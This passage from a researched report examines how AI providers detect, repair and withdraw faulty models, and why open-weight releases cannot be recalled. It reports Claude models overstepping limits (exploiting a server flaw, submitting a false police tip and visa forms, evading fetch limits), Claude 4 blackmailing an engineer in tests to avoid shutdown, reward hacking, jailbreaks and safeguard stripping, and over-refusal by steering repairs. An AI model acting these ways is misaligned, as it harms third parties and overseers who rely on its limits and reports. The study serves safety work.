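Reuters then asked nine reporters to test the remedy with photographs of themselves and one another. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and for 29 of 43 at the end of the month, often after the reporters had written that the person in the picture didn't consent. The remedy had largely stopped the flood of such images in Grok's public replies, but people could still make them in private. A provider that changes a hosted model's behaviour in one product still has to change it everywhere else people can use the model.

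### Claude's actions on real websites

The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 happened during tests and internal use, so no customer was there to complain. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models:

- exploiting a software flaw to run commands on somebody else's server
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
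- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages

The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and sent a message through the tip form. It wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description, but the page had no description.

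Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days later. The police learned of it on 7 October, according to most accounts, and called the delay "unacceptable". The police confirmed to Fortune that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators (*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026), so the harm was small, partly by luck.

Another model filed the 20 visa applications that later led federal agencies to publish reporting practices. A State Department official said it submitted one in May and the rest in August (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Anthropic discovered these in late September too. If someone had noticed the May application within a week or two, the company might have prevented the other 19.

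A provider's logs shorten the detection delay only if someone searches them for the right thing. In both cases Anthropic had the evidence from the first day. It also had more reason than usual to look, because in July it had disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic attributes most of these actions to "persistence", meaning that a model works around an obstacle instead of stopping. It thinks that in the case of the police tip, Claude was instead merely producing example content for its task. The company is changing its training but acknowledges that training alone isn't enough for now. It has also built tools to block such actions, and they stopped all the cases it described. That is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because engineers designed the tools after seeing those cases, and the next incident may look different.

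Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and plans to restore it only after confirming that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". Like Waymo's restrictions on freeway driving, this measure works before anyone fully understands the cause. The main drawback is that the tests are less realistic, so they may miss faults that appear only when a model can use real websites.

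### What it costs to withdraw a model

Withdrawing a popular model can upset far more people than suspending a company's own tests. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested that they had lost a companion or a tool they relied on. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, and it also made GPT-5 warmer.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though given ChatGPT's audience that could mean several hundred thousand people. Thousands of them signed petitions to keep it. Developers could still access GPT-4o through the API, so other products could still use it.

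These users' distress matters, and some of them had probably benefited from the model. But emotional dependence was one of the dangers OpenAI was trying to reduce. The people most attached to GPT-4o may have included many of those it was harming, so complaints are a poor guide to whether a withdrawal is justified. Longer notice and help with the change would reduce the distress, but longer notice would also keep people using the model, which is hard to defend if it is encouraging suicide or psychosis.

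Businesses lost access to models much more suddenly in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model for general use, on 9 June. Three days later the US government ordered it to stop all foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only selected organisations could use. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it switched both models off for everyone.

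The government acted over a possible danger rather than a known injury. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested eight other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the shutdown did little to protect anyone from this technique. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it also reports that government researchers had tested its safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

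Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. In a hypothetical case where 100 of every 10 million requests use the technique and the classifier wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest, it would stop 99 bad requests and about 50,000 harmless ones. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8, so most of those users would get a weaker answer rather than none.

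The same older model, Opus 4.8, made the shutdown itself less disruptive. *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (The State of AI, 2026) reports that running sessions failed on several cloud services, while new requests went to Opus 4.8. Companies that had spent the week building Fable 5 into their products had to change their plans. Shah (2026), in *Ship It, Then Apologize*, argues that AI companies recover from such episodes while their customers bear most of the cost. He wants developers to design products that can be switched off without leaving people stranded. Neither article estimates the losses.

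Few businesses depended on Galactica when Meta withdrew it, but cloud providers now offer new models from the day of release, so customers can depend on them almost immediately. This makes a tested fallback more valuable, because with one a provider can withdraw a dangerous model with much less damage.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that if every narrow way around a safeguard justified a recall, new releases by all the leading developers would essentially stop. The company has since proposed scoring such techniques by how much they add to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack they help with, and how easy they are to find and use. An agreed scale would help governments and companies decide in advance which discoveries justify a shutdown, although they would still have to agree on the scores.

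### How the cases compare

The table compares the cases. For the two deaths, the detection delay runs from the death to the lawsuit, because nobody outside the companies knows exactly when they first recognised the problem. The real delay could be shorter if the companies knew before the lawsuit, or longer if the harm began well before the death.

| Case | Detection delay | Time from detection to remedy | What happened afterwards |
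|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | About 3 days | Prompt changed the same day; rollback finished about 2 days later | The earlier version still flattered some users |
| Character.AI, death of Sewell Setzer | 237 days | First safeguards the same day; open-ended chats ended for minors after 13 months | Testers found frequent harm before the ban |
| ChatGPT, death of Adam Raine | 137 days | Parental controls after 34 days; updated model after 38 | Better results in OpenAI's tests; effect on deaths unknown |
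| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Under 16 hours | Within the same 16 hours | Another antisemitic answer within a week |
| Grok's sexualised images | Press reports by May 2025; mass use from late December | About 8 months from the first reports to the January restrictions | Images for 45 of 55 test prompts, then 29 of 43 |
| Claude's false police tip, July 2026 | 72 days | Internet access suspended within 11 days | Company says the activity has stopped |
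| Fable 5, June 2026 | No known harm | Withdrawn 3 days after release; back after 19 days | New classifier blocks over 99% of attempts with the reported technique |

The quickest repairs reversed a recent change, because the provider knew what to undo. Reports of suicides and delusions did not point to one faulty update, so there was no obviously safe version to go back to. xAI could have switched off image editing in May 2025 without understanding the model, so the eight-month delay had more to do with the company's choices than with technical difficulty.

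### Which failures become cases

We can't tell from these cases how quickly companies usually notice and repair faults, because faults that nobody notices never become cases, and people notice conspicuous faults first. Anyone can recognise praise for Hitler in a public post, and many users shared ChatGPT's absurd compliments as jokes. If a model made thousands of lonely people slightly lonelier, users would have no such obvious example to share.

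The bias can be large. Suppose chatbots have 100 faults, 20 obvious and 80 subtle. People notice 18 of the obvious ones, each after three days, and 8 of the subtle ones, each after 300 days. The median detection delay in a table of these 26 cases will be three days, even though 74 faults are still unnoticed. Qualys's median patching time is biased in the same way, because it excludes unpatched machines.

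Recent years will look especially good, because a fault from this autumn that takes two years to discover can't appear in any table until 2028.

Providers can reduce the bias by searching their records instead of waiting for complaints. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that the results depend on which records are searched. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while preparing transcripts for an outside evaluator, it found a fourth case, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

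This is much better evidence than a lack of complaints, though a search can still miss what it isn't designed to find. Anthropic published the result on 9 September and discovered the false police tip 19 days later. Using Claude to check Claude's behaviour is also risky, because whatever led the model to cause a problem may also keep it from recognising that problem in a transcript.

A company that searches harder for incidents will also appear to have more of them. Google's Gemini model guessed its way into three real companies' websites during a test in May 2026, and Bot Mutiny reports that Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it. Counting published incidents therefore makes a secretive company look safer than a frank one. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but called for independent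 verification. Outside auditors could compare companies more fairly, at least on harms that appear in the logs, if they could check a random sample of transcripts from every provider by the same method.

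## Experiments: whether a repair to a model holds

After most chatbot incidents, outsiders learn that the company changed something but can't tell how much harm the change prevented. Experiments give better evidence because researchers can repair one copy of a model, leave another unchanged and give both the same requests. Any difference in their responses larger than chance would produce must then come from the repair.

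### How developers change what a model does

A model has no faulty line of code to replace, so developers have to change its behaviour in other ways. They can rewrite the system prompt, though the model may not follow it. They can retrain the model on examples of better behaviour, or add a filter that blocks dangerous requests or answers. They can also use activation steering, which pushes the model's internal calculations towards refusal while it runs, without changing its weights.

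All of these methods can correct too little or restrict too much. Suppose a model has explained how to make a weapon. If developers train it to refuse that exact question, it may still answer a reworded one, but if they train it to refuse every question about weapons, it will also refuse questions from history students. Developers usually have only a few examples of the fault and must guess how far it extends.

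### Blocking an attack after one example

Some of the most favourable evidence concerns jailbreaks, which are requests written to get a model to do something it has been trained to refuse. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Rapid Response* that developers learn to block each new kind of jailbreak soon after it appears, instead of looking for a defence that no jailbreak can beat.

The researchers tested this on six known kinds of attack and three models, each with a filter that checked requests first. In the hardest version of the test, the defence had only one successful example of each kind. A language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example about other harmful subjects, and the researchers retrained the filter on these imitations and on harmless requests. They then tried new attacks of the same kinds and altered versions unlike anything in the filter's training.

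The retrained filter cut the success rate by 99.6% for similar attacks and 93.6% for altered ones. About 12% of all the attacks succeeded when the filter was trained without the imitations, compared with 1.3% when it was trained on the full set. The retrained filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

These results are impressive, but the attacks were set in advance. A real attacker would study the new filter and look for a way around it. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the company could recognise a successful attack afterwards, a step that failed for 72 days in the false police tip case. They think rapid response works best when each failure does little harm, and may not be enough when a single answer could do great harm.

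### Filters that learn from live traffic

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method used in a commercial filter from Sangfor, a Chinese security company that employs some of the researchers. When staff confirm a new threat, they supply at least 30 examples. AI agents then write about 4,000 training samples, half harmful and half harmless, and retrain the filter. The new version can replace the old one only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one.

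This process took 16 to 24 hours per threat, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did it by hand. Between April and June 2026 it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language in which the AI agents weren't proficient enough to write good training samples. Earlier repairs also lasted. The filter scored 96.7 on requests rewritten in classical Chinese when Sangfor first fixed that weakness, and 96.2 after five more updates. Each update retrains the filter from scratch on the samples for every threat so far, which is probably why updates undo so little of the earlier repairs.

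In the earlier example of a product with a billion uses a day, making the remedy in one day instead of ten would prevent 900 of the 1,000 harms that occur during that stage. But Sangfor's 16 to 24 hours don't include the time before anyone notices the threat.

Automatic detection doesn't always solve that problem. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that updates itself when it encounters unusual requests. In the paper's own tests, the filter learned to block some simple attacks after two updates without losing what it had learned before. But when Ming and colleagues tried it on two new kinds of misinformation, the messages looked so ordinary that the filter never started an update. On one of the two kinds, it scored 19 out of 100, while Sangfor's updated filter scored 99.

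Anthropic has rebuilt the filters that keep its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers had found ways past the previous system, which checked requests and answers separately. The new filter reads each answer together with the request. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, about half the rate. The improvement could be luck, since the old rate would have produced only about four weaknesses in 226,000 attempts.

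After later changes, the filter needed much less computation and was less disruptive. The final version flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, while the original system had refused 0.38%. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a single method that got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as those of an unprotected model. Experts outside the main testing programme found such methods for an intermediate version, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. A filter can therefore become both stronger and less disruptive, but developers will probably have to keep repairing it.

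### Harmless requests that a repair blocks

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) studied how trying to block one request affects similar requests. They collected 400 cases in which open models had given usable answers to harmful requests. For each case they tested, they used 19 variations of the harmful request and 10 harmless requests that shared either its structure or its alarming words. They then applied four kinds of activation steering to four small models. The table shows some of the results.

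| Model and repair | Harmful requests refused | Harmless look-alikes answered | Change in general knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, none | 40.1% | 98.6% | – |
| Qwen 3B, AlphaSteer | 92.5% | 94.2% | −4.9 points |
| Llama 8B, none | 31.2% | 97.1% | – |
| Llama 8B, CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | −0.1 points |
| Gemma 4B, none | 18.2% | 98.8% | – |
| Gemma 4B, AdaSteer | 87.6% | 86.7% | −4.0 points |
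| Gemma 4B, AST | 87.1% | 28.4% | −17.2 points |

The last two repairs blocked almost the same share of harmful requests, but one of them also refused most of the harmless ones. A developer could overlook this kind of damage. After the Llama repair, the model's general knowledge score hardly changed, but it refused 29% of the harmless look-alikes, up from 3%.

These look-alikes are much closer to dangerous requests than most of what people ask, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. The people refused might include nurses, security researchers and others with good reasons to ask about dangerous things.

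The result also makes some encouraging findings harder to interpret. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a small add-on that cut one model's rate of toxic output from 92.5% to 18.3% while lowering its general knowledge score by only 0.6 points. But that score doesn't measure whether the model also stopped answering harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

### Faults that return in the right context

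A repair can also hide a fault from tests without removing it from the model. Anthropic found this in a November 2025 study of reward hacking (gaming the score a model receives in training, for example by making a program pass its tests without doing its job). Models that learned to do this also began to misbehave in other ways.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to repair models that misbehaved. Ordinary safety training removed the misbehaviour in tests that resembled a chat. But up to 70% of it remained in agentic tasks, where a model takes actions on its own, so a company that tested only conversations would have thought the problem was solved.

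Another remedy, inoculation prompting, did better and reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%. Developers tell the model during training that the behaviour is allowed in this case, to make it less likely to connect the behaviour with being bad in general. Anthropic has started using the method to train Claude.

Dubiński and colleagues tested three remedies on faults they had deliberately created. They trained models on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user. This training can make a model give harmful or hateful answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers then asked the models ordinary questions, with and without a cue that resembled the bad training data.

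Mixing the bad data with good data mostly hid the problem. GPT-4o trained on one part insecure code to four parts harmless conversation gave bad answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. When the researchers told it to format its answers like code, the rate rose to 22.3%. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was recipes for fish dishes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest was normal recipes for other food. The model gave no bad answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were bad when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

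Training on good data afterwards is closer to what a developer would do after an incident, and it worked much better. After training on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation, GPT-4o gave bad answers 0.41% of the time with the code cue. This was still about ten times the rate without the cue, but for many harms a rate that low would be a successful repair.

In a test of inoculation prompting, the training data made a model take on the character of Hitler when a question came in a particular format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Most of the inoculated models did so in no more than 1% of their answers, but the rate rose to nearly 100% when the prompt included the inoculation instruction from training. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", sometimes brought the character back.

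The remedy left less of the fault behind when models trained on their own answers or on examples that included reasoning. In one test, including the reasoning cut the rate of bad answers from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training instruction was present. This may help explain why the method worked well for Anthropic, whose models reason during training and learn from their own attempts.

These were small experiments with artificial faults, and the researchers knew which cues to try because they had chosen the bad data. A developer repairing an unexpected fault might never think to try a cue like the fishing trip.

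### How Anthropic repaired a tendency to blackmail

Anthropic faced a similar problem with its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think the main cause was a gap in Claude's safety training, nearly all of which consisted of conversations without tools. Claude therefore had little practice at behaving well when it could act.

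Researchers tried the obvious repair of training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted temptations very similar to those in the tests, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values and reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

A quite different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, worked even better for its size. Training on it improved test results as much as training on a set 28 times larger that closely resembled the tests, and the model also behaved better in a broader assessment. This is good evidence that the repair went beyond the original scenarios.

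Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on near-copies of a test may "narrowly fix the symptom without addressing the underlying problem". Claude Sonnet 4.5 received such training, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received it. Training on a test also makes a good score weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere.

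*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) suggests that the difficulty is not just too little training. In its experiments, models learned to imitate a safe teacher about as easily as an unsafe one on the tasks they practised, but they had much more trouble carrying the safe teacher's behaviour over to new tasks. What counts as safe depends on the task in complicated ways, so a model that has learned not to delete files without asking may not know when to ask before sending an email.

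A repair may also work differently on another model. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on what they had previously learned about how they were meant to behave. Developers therefore need to retest an old repair on each new model.

After making progress on blackmail, Anthropic reported other failures in simulated workplaces, including agents that altered records or hid a code change. These findings show that a company can fix the behaviour it has found while related ones remain, but they don't mean that the blackmail repair failed.

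### What an update can break

Most updates to a model are meant to improve many things at once, and they usually make some of its answers worse. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small open models. The newer versions were better on average, but on one set of coding problems, each failed 17 to 40 of the problems its predecessor had solved. The older versions had each solved between 121 and 296 problems in that set.

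Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs that a new version would get such a question wrong, such as low confidence or a large change from the old version's answer. No sign worked best across all the tasks and updates. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old version. This raised accuracy by 1.8 points in the best of the three cases they highlight, but brought no clear gain in the other two, because the old version also missed some questions that the new one would have answered correctly.

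These figures come from general updates, so they don't show how often safety repairs break things. But they give some support for businesses' decisions to delay switching to a new version, even if that means going without a safety fix for a while.

Developers can only test for side effects they think of. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a method that compares answers from two versions of a model and looks for differences nobody had predicted. The differences it found included more factual errors, more contradictions within an answer and less willingness to correct a user's mistaken assumption. Running this comparison before each release would be a sensible precaution, especially after a change meant to affect only one behaviour.

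Later training can also undo an earlier repair. Several studies of chatbots have found that even harmless further training can weaken a model's safety. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), however, reports that agents trained to avoid risky actions while using simulated tools kept 84% of the safety improvement after they were trained to be more helpful. A developer may therefore be able to keep improving a product without losing most of an earlier fix, though it would have to measure how much remained.

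### From chosen failures to real ones

An experiment can show that a repair caused an improvement, but only on the failures the researchers chose to test. Suppose a repair stops 95% of the harm in the cases a company tested, and those cases resemble half of the harm in actual use. If the repair stops only 20% of the other half, it stops 57.5% of the harm overall. The company would need to know what the other half looks like to discover this.

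A model with a perfect test score can also still do a great deal of harm. If a developer asks eight questions 100 times each and gets no bad answers, the developer can use the rule of three to rule out only bad-answer rates above about 1 in 270. A model that answers 100 million similar requests a day could still give up to about 370,000 bad answers daily. Asking more questions helps only if they resemble what people will ask.

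The provider of a hosted model can partly close this gap by first giving the repair to a random share of users. It should look for the harm in both groups' conversations and also count needless refusals. If the harm is too serious to leave anyone without the repair, the provider should release it to everyone at once and compare the days before and after. That comparison is weaker evidence, but it is still much better than assuming that the repair worked.

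## Open-weight models: releases that cannot be recalled

The developer of an open-weight model can fix it as well as any hosted provider could, but can't install the fix on other people's computers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI releases from 2025. OpenAI rolled back its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

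The comparison is about what OpenAI could have done, not about a known fault in gpt-oss-120b that called for a recall. If a developer took five days to notice and repair a fault, a model with 3 million downloads a month would be downloaded about 500,000 times in the meantime. Fewer people than that would have the model, because automated systems often download the same files repeatedly.

### Why a recall fails

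Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has a complete working copy on their own computer. The copy runs without contacting the developer, so it keeps working after the developer takes the original down. Anyone with a copy can share it or upload it to another site under a different name.

Many holders also change the model. They may compress it by storing each weight less precisely, so that it runs on a cheaper computer, or train it further for their own purposes. Either change produces a different file, so a search for exact copies will miss it. A business may then build the altered model into an app and sell the app to people who don't know which model it contains. By then, the people who would need to act on a warning may never have heard of the original developer.

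The developer of an open-weight model usually has no list of the people who have copies. Hugging Face counts downloads, but the count doesn't show who has a copy now. Some developers make people register before downloading, though a registered user can still give the files to someone else. The developer can only publish a corrected version and announce it. Anyone who has trained the old version further would have to repeat that training on the new one and test the result.

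A licence doesn't solve the problem either. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write that open-weight models come with "no undo button", and that people allegedly used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

Some people who have copies of a model will actively resist a repair. Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can leave out its filters and, with a little further training, stop it refusing requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of one of Meta's larger models for less than $200 of computing. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already shared thousands of text models altered specifically to disable their safeguards.

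If someone stole a hosted model's weights, the developer could not recall them either. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but they doubt that current data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

### Flagged models that people still use

The best evidence on how faulty models spread comes from *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026), which traced 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a public security database had flagged as vulnerable. A model counts as vulnerable here if its file can run hidden code when someone opens it, if someone has altered its structure so that a secret trigger produces manipulated answers, or if it carries out unsafe operations while it runs. These flaws mostly have nothing to do with how a model learned to behave, and a model that gives dangerous medical advice would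 not count.

| Where the researchers looked | Flagged models they found there | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 projects |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Derivatives on Hugging Face | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives |
| Public apps on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 apps |

More than three-quarters of the flagged models appear in none of the public code. The true spread is wider, because the researchers couldn't search private code and could find derivatives only where the maker had named the parent model. But some of the mentions are harmless. Developers use the most-mentioned model only to test their software. The counts also don't show how many people adopted a model after the warning and how many were already using it.

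One small model, which judges whether a text is positive or negative, gives a rough idea of a completion rate. It has had more than 655,000 downloads, and 449 public projects mention it. Its file format allows hidden code to run. Switching to a safer format doesn't change the model's behaviour, so this is about as easy as repairing a model gets, yet only four of its 24 derivatives (17%) use the safer format. That figure is much closer to the 6% for consumer products already in people's homes than to the 61% for cars, though one family of models can't establish a general rate.

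Nguyen and colleagues also looked for recurring patterns in the code that loads flagged models. None of the patterns they found included a check on where the model came from. A warning on a model's web page therefore won't affect a program that downloads the model automatically unless somebody reads the page and changes the program.

Open models also depend on ordinary software packages, which should be easier to repair. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the code published with 52 open models. Of the models that came with a list of required packages, 75.8% listed at least one version with a known flaw. Only nine of the 52 projects showed any fixes for such flaws. Half of the package updates came within 11 days of a safe version's release, but that figure excludes projects that never made a repair. Half of the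 flaws had gone undisclosed for more than 56 months, compared with 39 months for software in the same programming language generally.

### Face datasets after their withdrawal

Datasets spread much as open weights do, and researchers have had longer to observe what happens when someone withdraws one. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) studied nearly 1,000 papers that cited three image datasets for recognising faces or people. The creators had retracted two of the datasets after criticism over privacy: DukeMTMC, made from videos of people on Duke University's campus, and MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of celebrity photographs.

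Duke took its dataset down in June 2019. In a blog post about the research, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, the same researchers reported at least 135 papers published after that date that used the data. At least 116 of them used it through a dataset that someone else had derived from the original and that stayed online. The original MS-Celeb-1M remained available through file-sharing and archive sites, as did models trained on it.

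Some of these papers must describe work that researchers had finished before the withdrawal, but that explanation is less plausible for later papers, and use continued well into 2020. In a sample of a fifth of the papers, 73 from 2020 used DukeMTMC or its derivatives and 54 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives, which suggests several hundred in total.

The creators also said little about whether they wanted others to stop using the data. A researcher who found a dead link might have assumed a server had failed. An AI developer who withdraws a model could easily avoid this mistake by explaining the fault and asking the makers of derivatives to withdraw those too. This would help with people who mean well, probably including most of the researchers in these studies.

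### Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its copies

The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an example of a model that was withdrawn. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a collection of more than 5 billion captioned images that developers used for training, included child abuse images. David Thiel, one of the researchers, urged legitimate websites to stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion, particularly those that people often used to make abusive images and that had no safeguards against it (Fortune, 2023).

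The company Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face about eight months later, in late August 2024. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway described this as a planned retirement of models it no longer maintained. LAION had just released a cleaned version of its dataset. Thiel praised the improvement but also wanted websites to withdraw the "tainted models", since cleaning a dataset does not change models already trained on it.

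After Runway removed the model from Hugging Face, copies soon replaced it there under other people's names. The *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes one copy as a mirror of the retired model. Another copy, *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, links to a file identical to the one Runway had uploaded. Hugging Face could have taken these copies down too, so part of this failure was a choice and not a technical limit.

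### Whether delisting deters casual misuse

Supporters of delisting argue that removing a model from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can do some good even if copies remain elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues think it creates a significant barrier for many casual malicious users. Determined people can still get the model from another site or from someone who saved it.

A large test of delisting began in May 2025, when the model-sharing site Civitai said it would ban models made to imitate real people. Its payment processors had pressured it because many people used such models to make pornography of others without their consent. Civitai gave uploaders some time before it removed the models. Its users organised on the chat service Discord to save them, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that more than 5,000 of the banned models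 ended up on Hugging Face.

This is evidence against delisting by one website acting alone and with notice. The ban may still have deterred some people, since a casual user who found an empty page on Civitai may well have given up. We can't tell, because there are no figures for how many people used the models before and after they moved.

Even successful deterrence can leave most of the harm in place. In an invented example, 900 casual users each make one abusive image a week and 100 determined users each make 100. Delisting stops 80% of the casual users but only 10% of the determined ones. This cuts the number of people making such images by 73%, but the number of images by only 16%. Delisting is still worth doing because it takes little effort, and it would do more if the large websites shared lists of removed models and searched for altered copies.

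### Whether old models fall out of use

A withdrawn model may also matter less as people move on to better ones, and there is some evidence for this. Özcan and colleagues found that in July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. The archive page for Stable Diffusion 1.5 describes the model as several generations out of date and says the copy is there to preserve it for uses such as testing old models. That copy was downloaded three times in the latest month.

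Use of MS-Celeb-1M seems to have declined as well. An earlier count found 21 GitHub projects using it after its withdrawal, but *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four in December 2022. The two counts may not be comparable, since searching GitHub for the dataset's name returned almost nothing and the researchers had to rely on Google. Three downloads are also weak evidence about Stable Diffusion 1.5 as a whole, because the figure covers one minor copy and excludes everyone who already had the model.

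Use of a withdrawn model also takes time to fade. If it halves every six months, the total future harm equals nearly nine months of harm at the current rate, and if it halves every two years, the total is nearly three years' worth. By contrast, rolling back a hosted model ends the harm in a day or so.

The people who do the most harm with an open-weight model may be the slowest to replace it. A business has good reason to switch to a more capable model, but someone who uses a model because it lacks safeguards will keep it until an equally unrestricted one appears. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse imagery. When such users do switch, they continue the harm with another model that nobody can recall.

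### Removing Chinese models from American products

Businesses can also find it hard to give up a model, even when they want to. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It cited Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for tasks such as customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

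The chairmen warn that removing these models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars. They compare the models to telephone network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee called that equipment a threat in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) thinks the models could be harder to remove than that equipment, because people can adapt them, rename them and put them into other products without disclosing where they came from.

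This is a forecast based on a comparison, and the chairmen who made it want the country to build American alternatives. The comparison is also weak in one respect, since replacing a radio means sending someone up a tower, while a company can replace a model by changing its software. The chairmen write that replacing the derivatives can take months of work, much less than the years in their headline warning. Both could be right, since a company that knows it has a Chinese model might need months to replace it, but the country might need years to find out which products contain one.

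The chairmen's warning concerns models they distrust because of who made them, but any serious fault in a popular open model would raise the same problem. One group of their recommendations has the heading "Know What Is Running". If sellers had to list the models inside their products, a developer's warning would reach some of the people who need it, much as vehicle registrations help carmakers find owners. Such lists would not cover criminals or people who run a model at home.

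### Filtering the training data

Developers of open-weight models have more reason to prevent dangerous abilities before release, because so few copies may ever be fixed. One way is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with knowledge related to biological weapons.

They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on the same general mixture of text. For some models, they first removed documents about the dangerous topics. A simple program set aside any document containing at least two words from a list. In one version of the filter, a small AI model then read those documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. The strictest version removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training, including many harmless ones.

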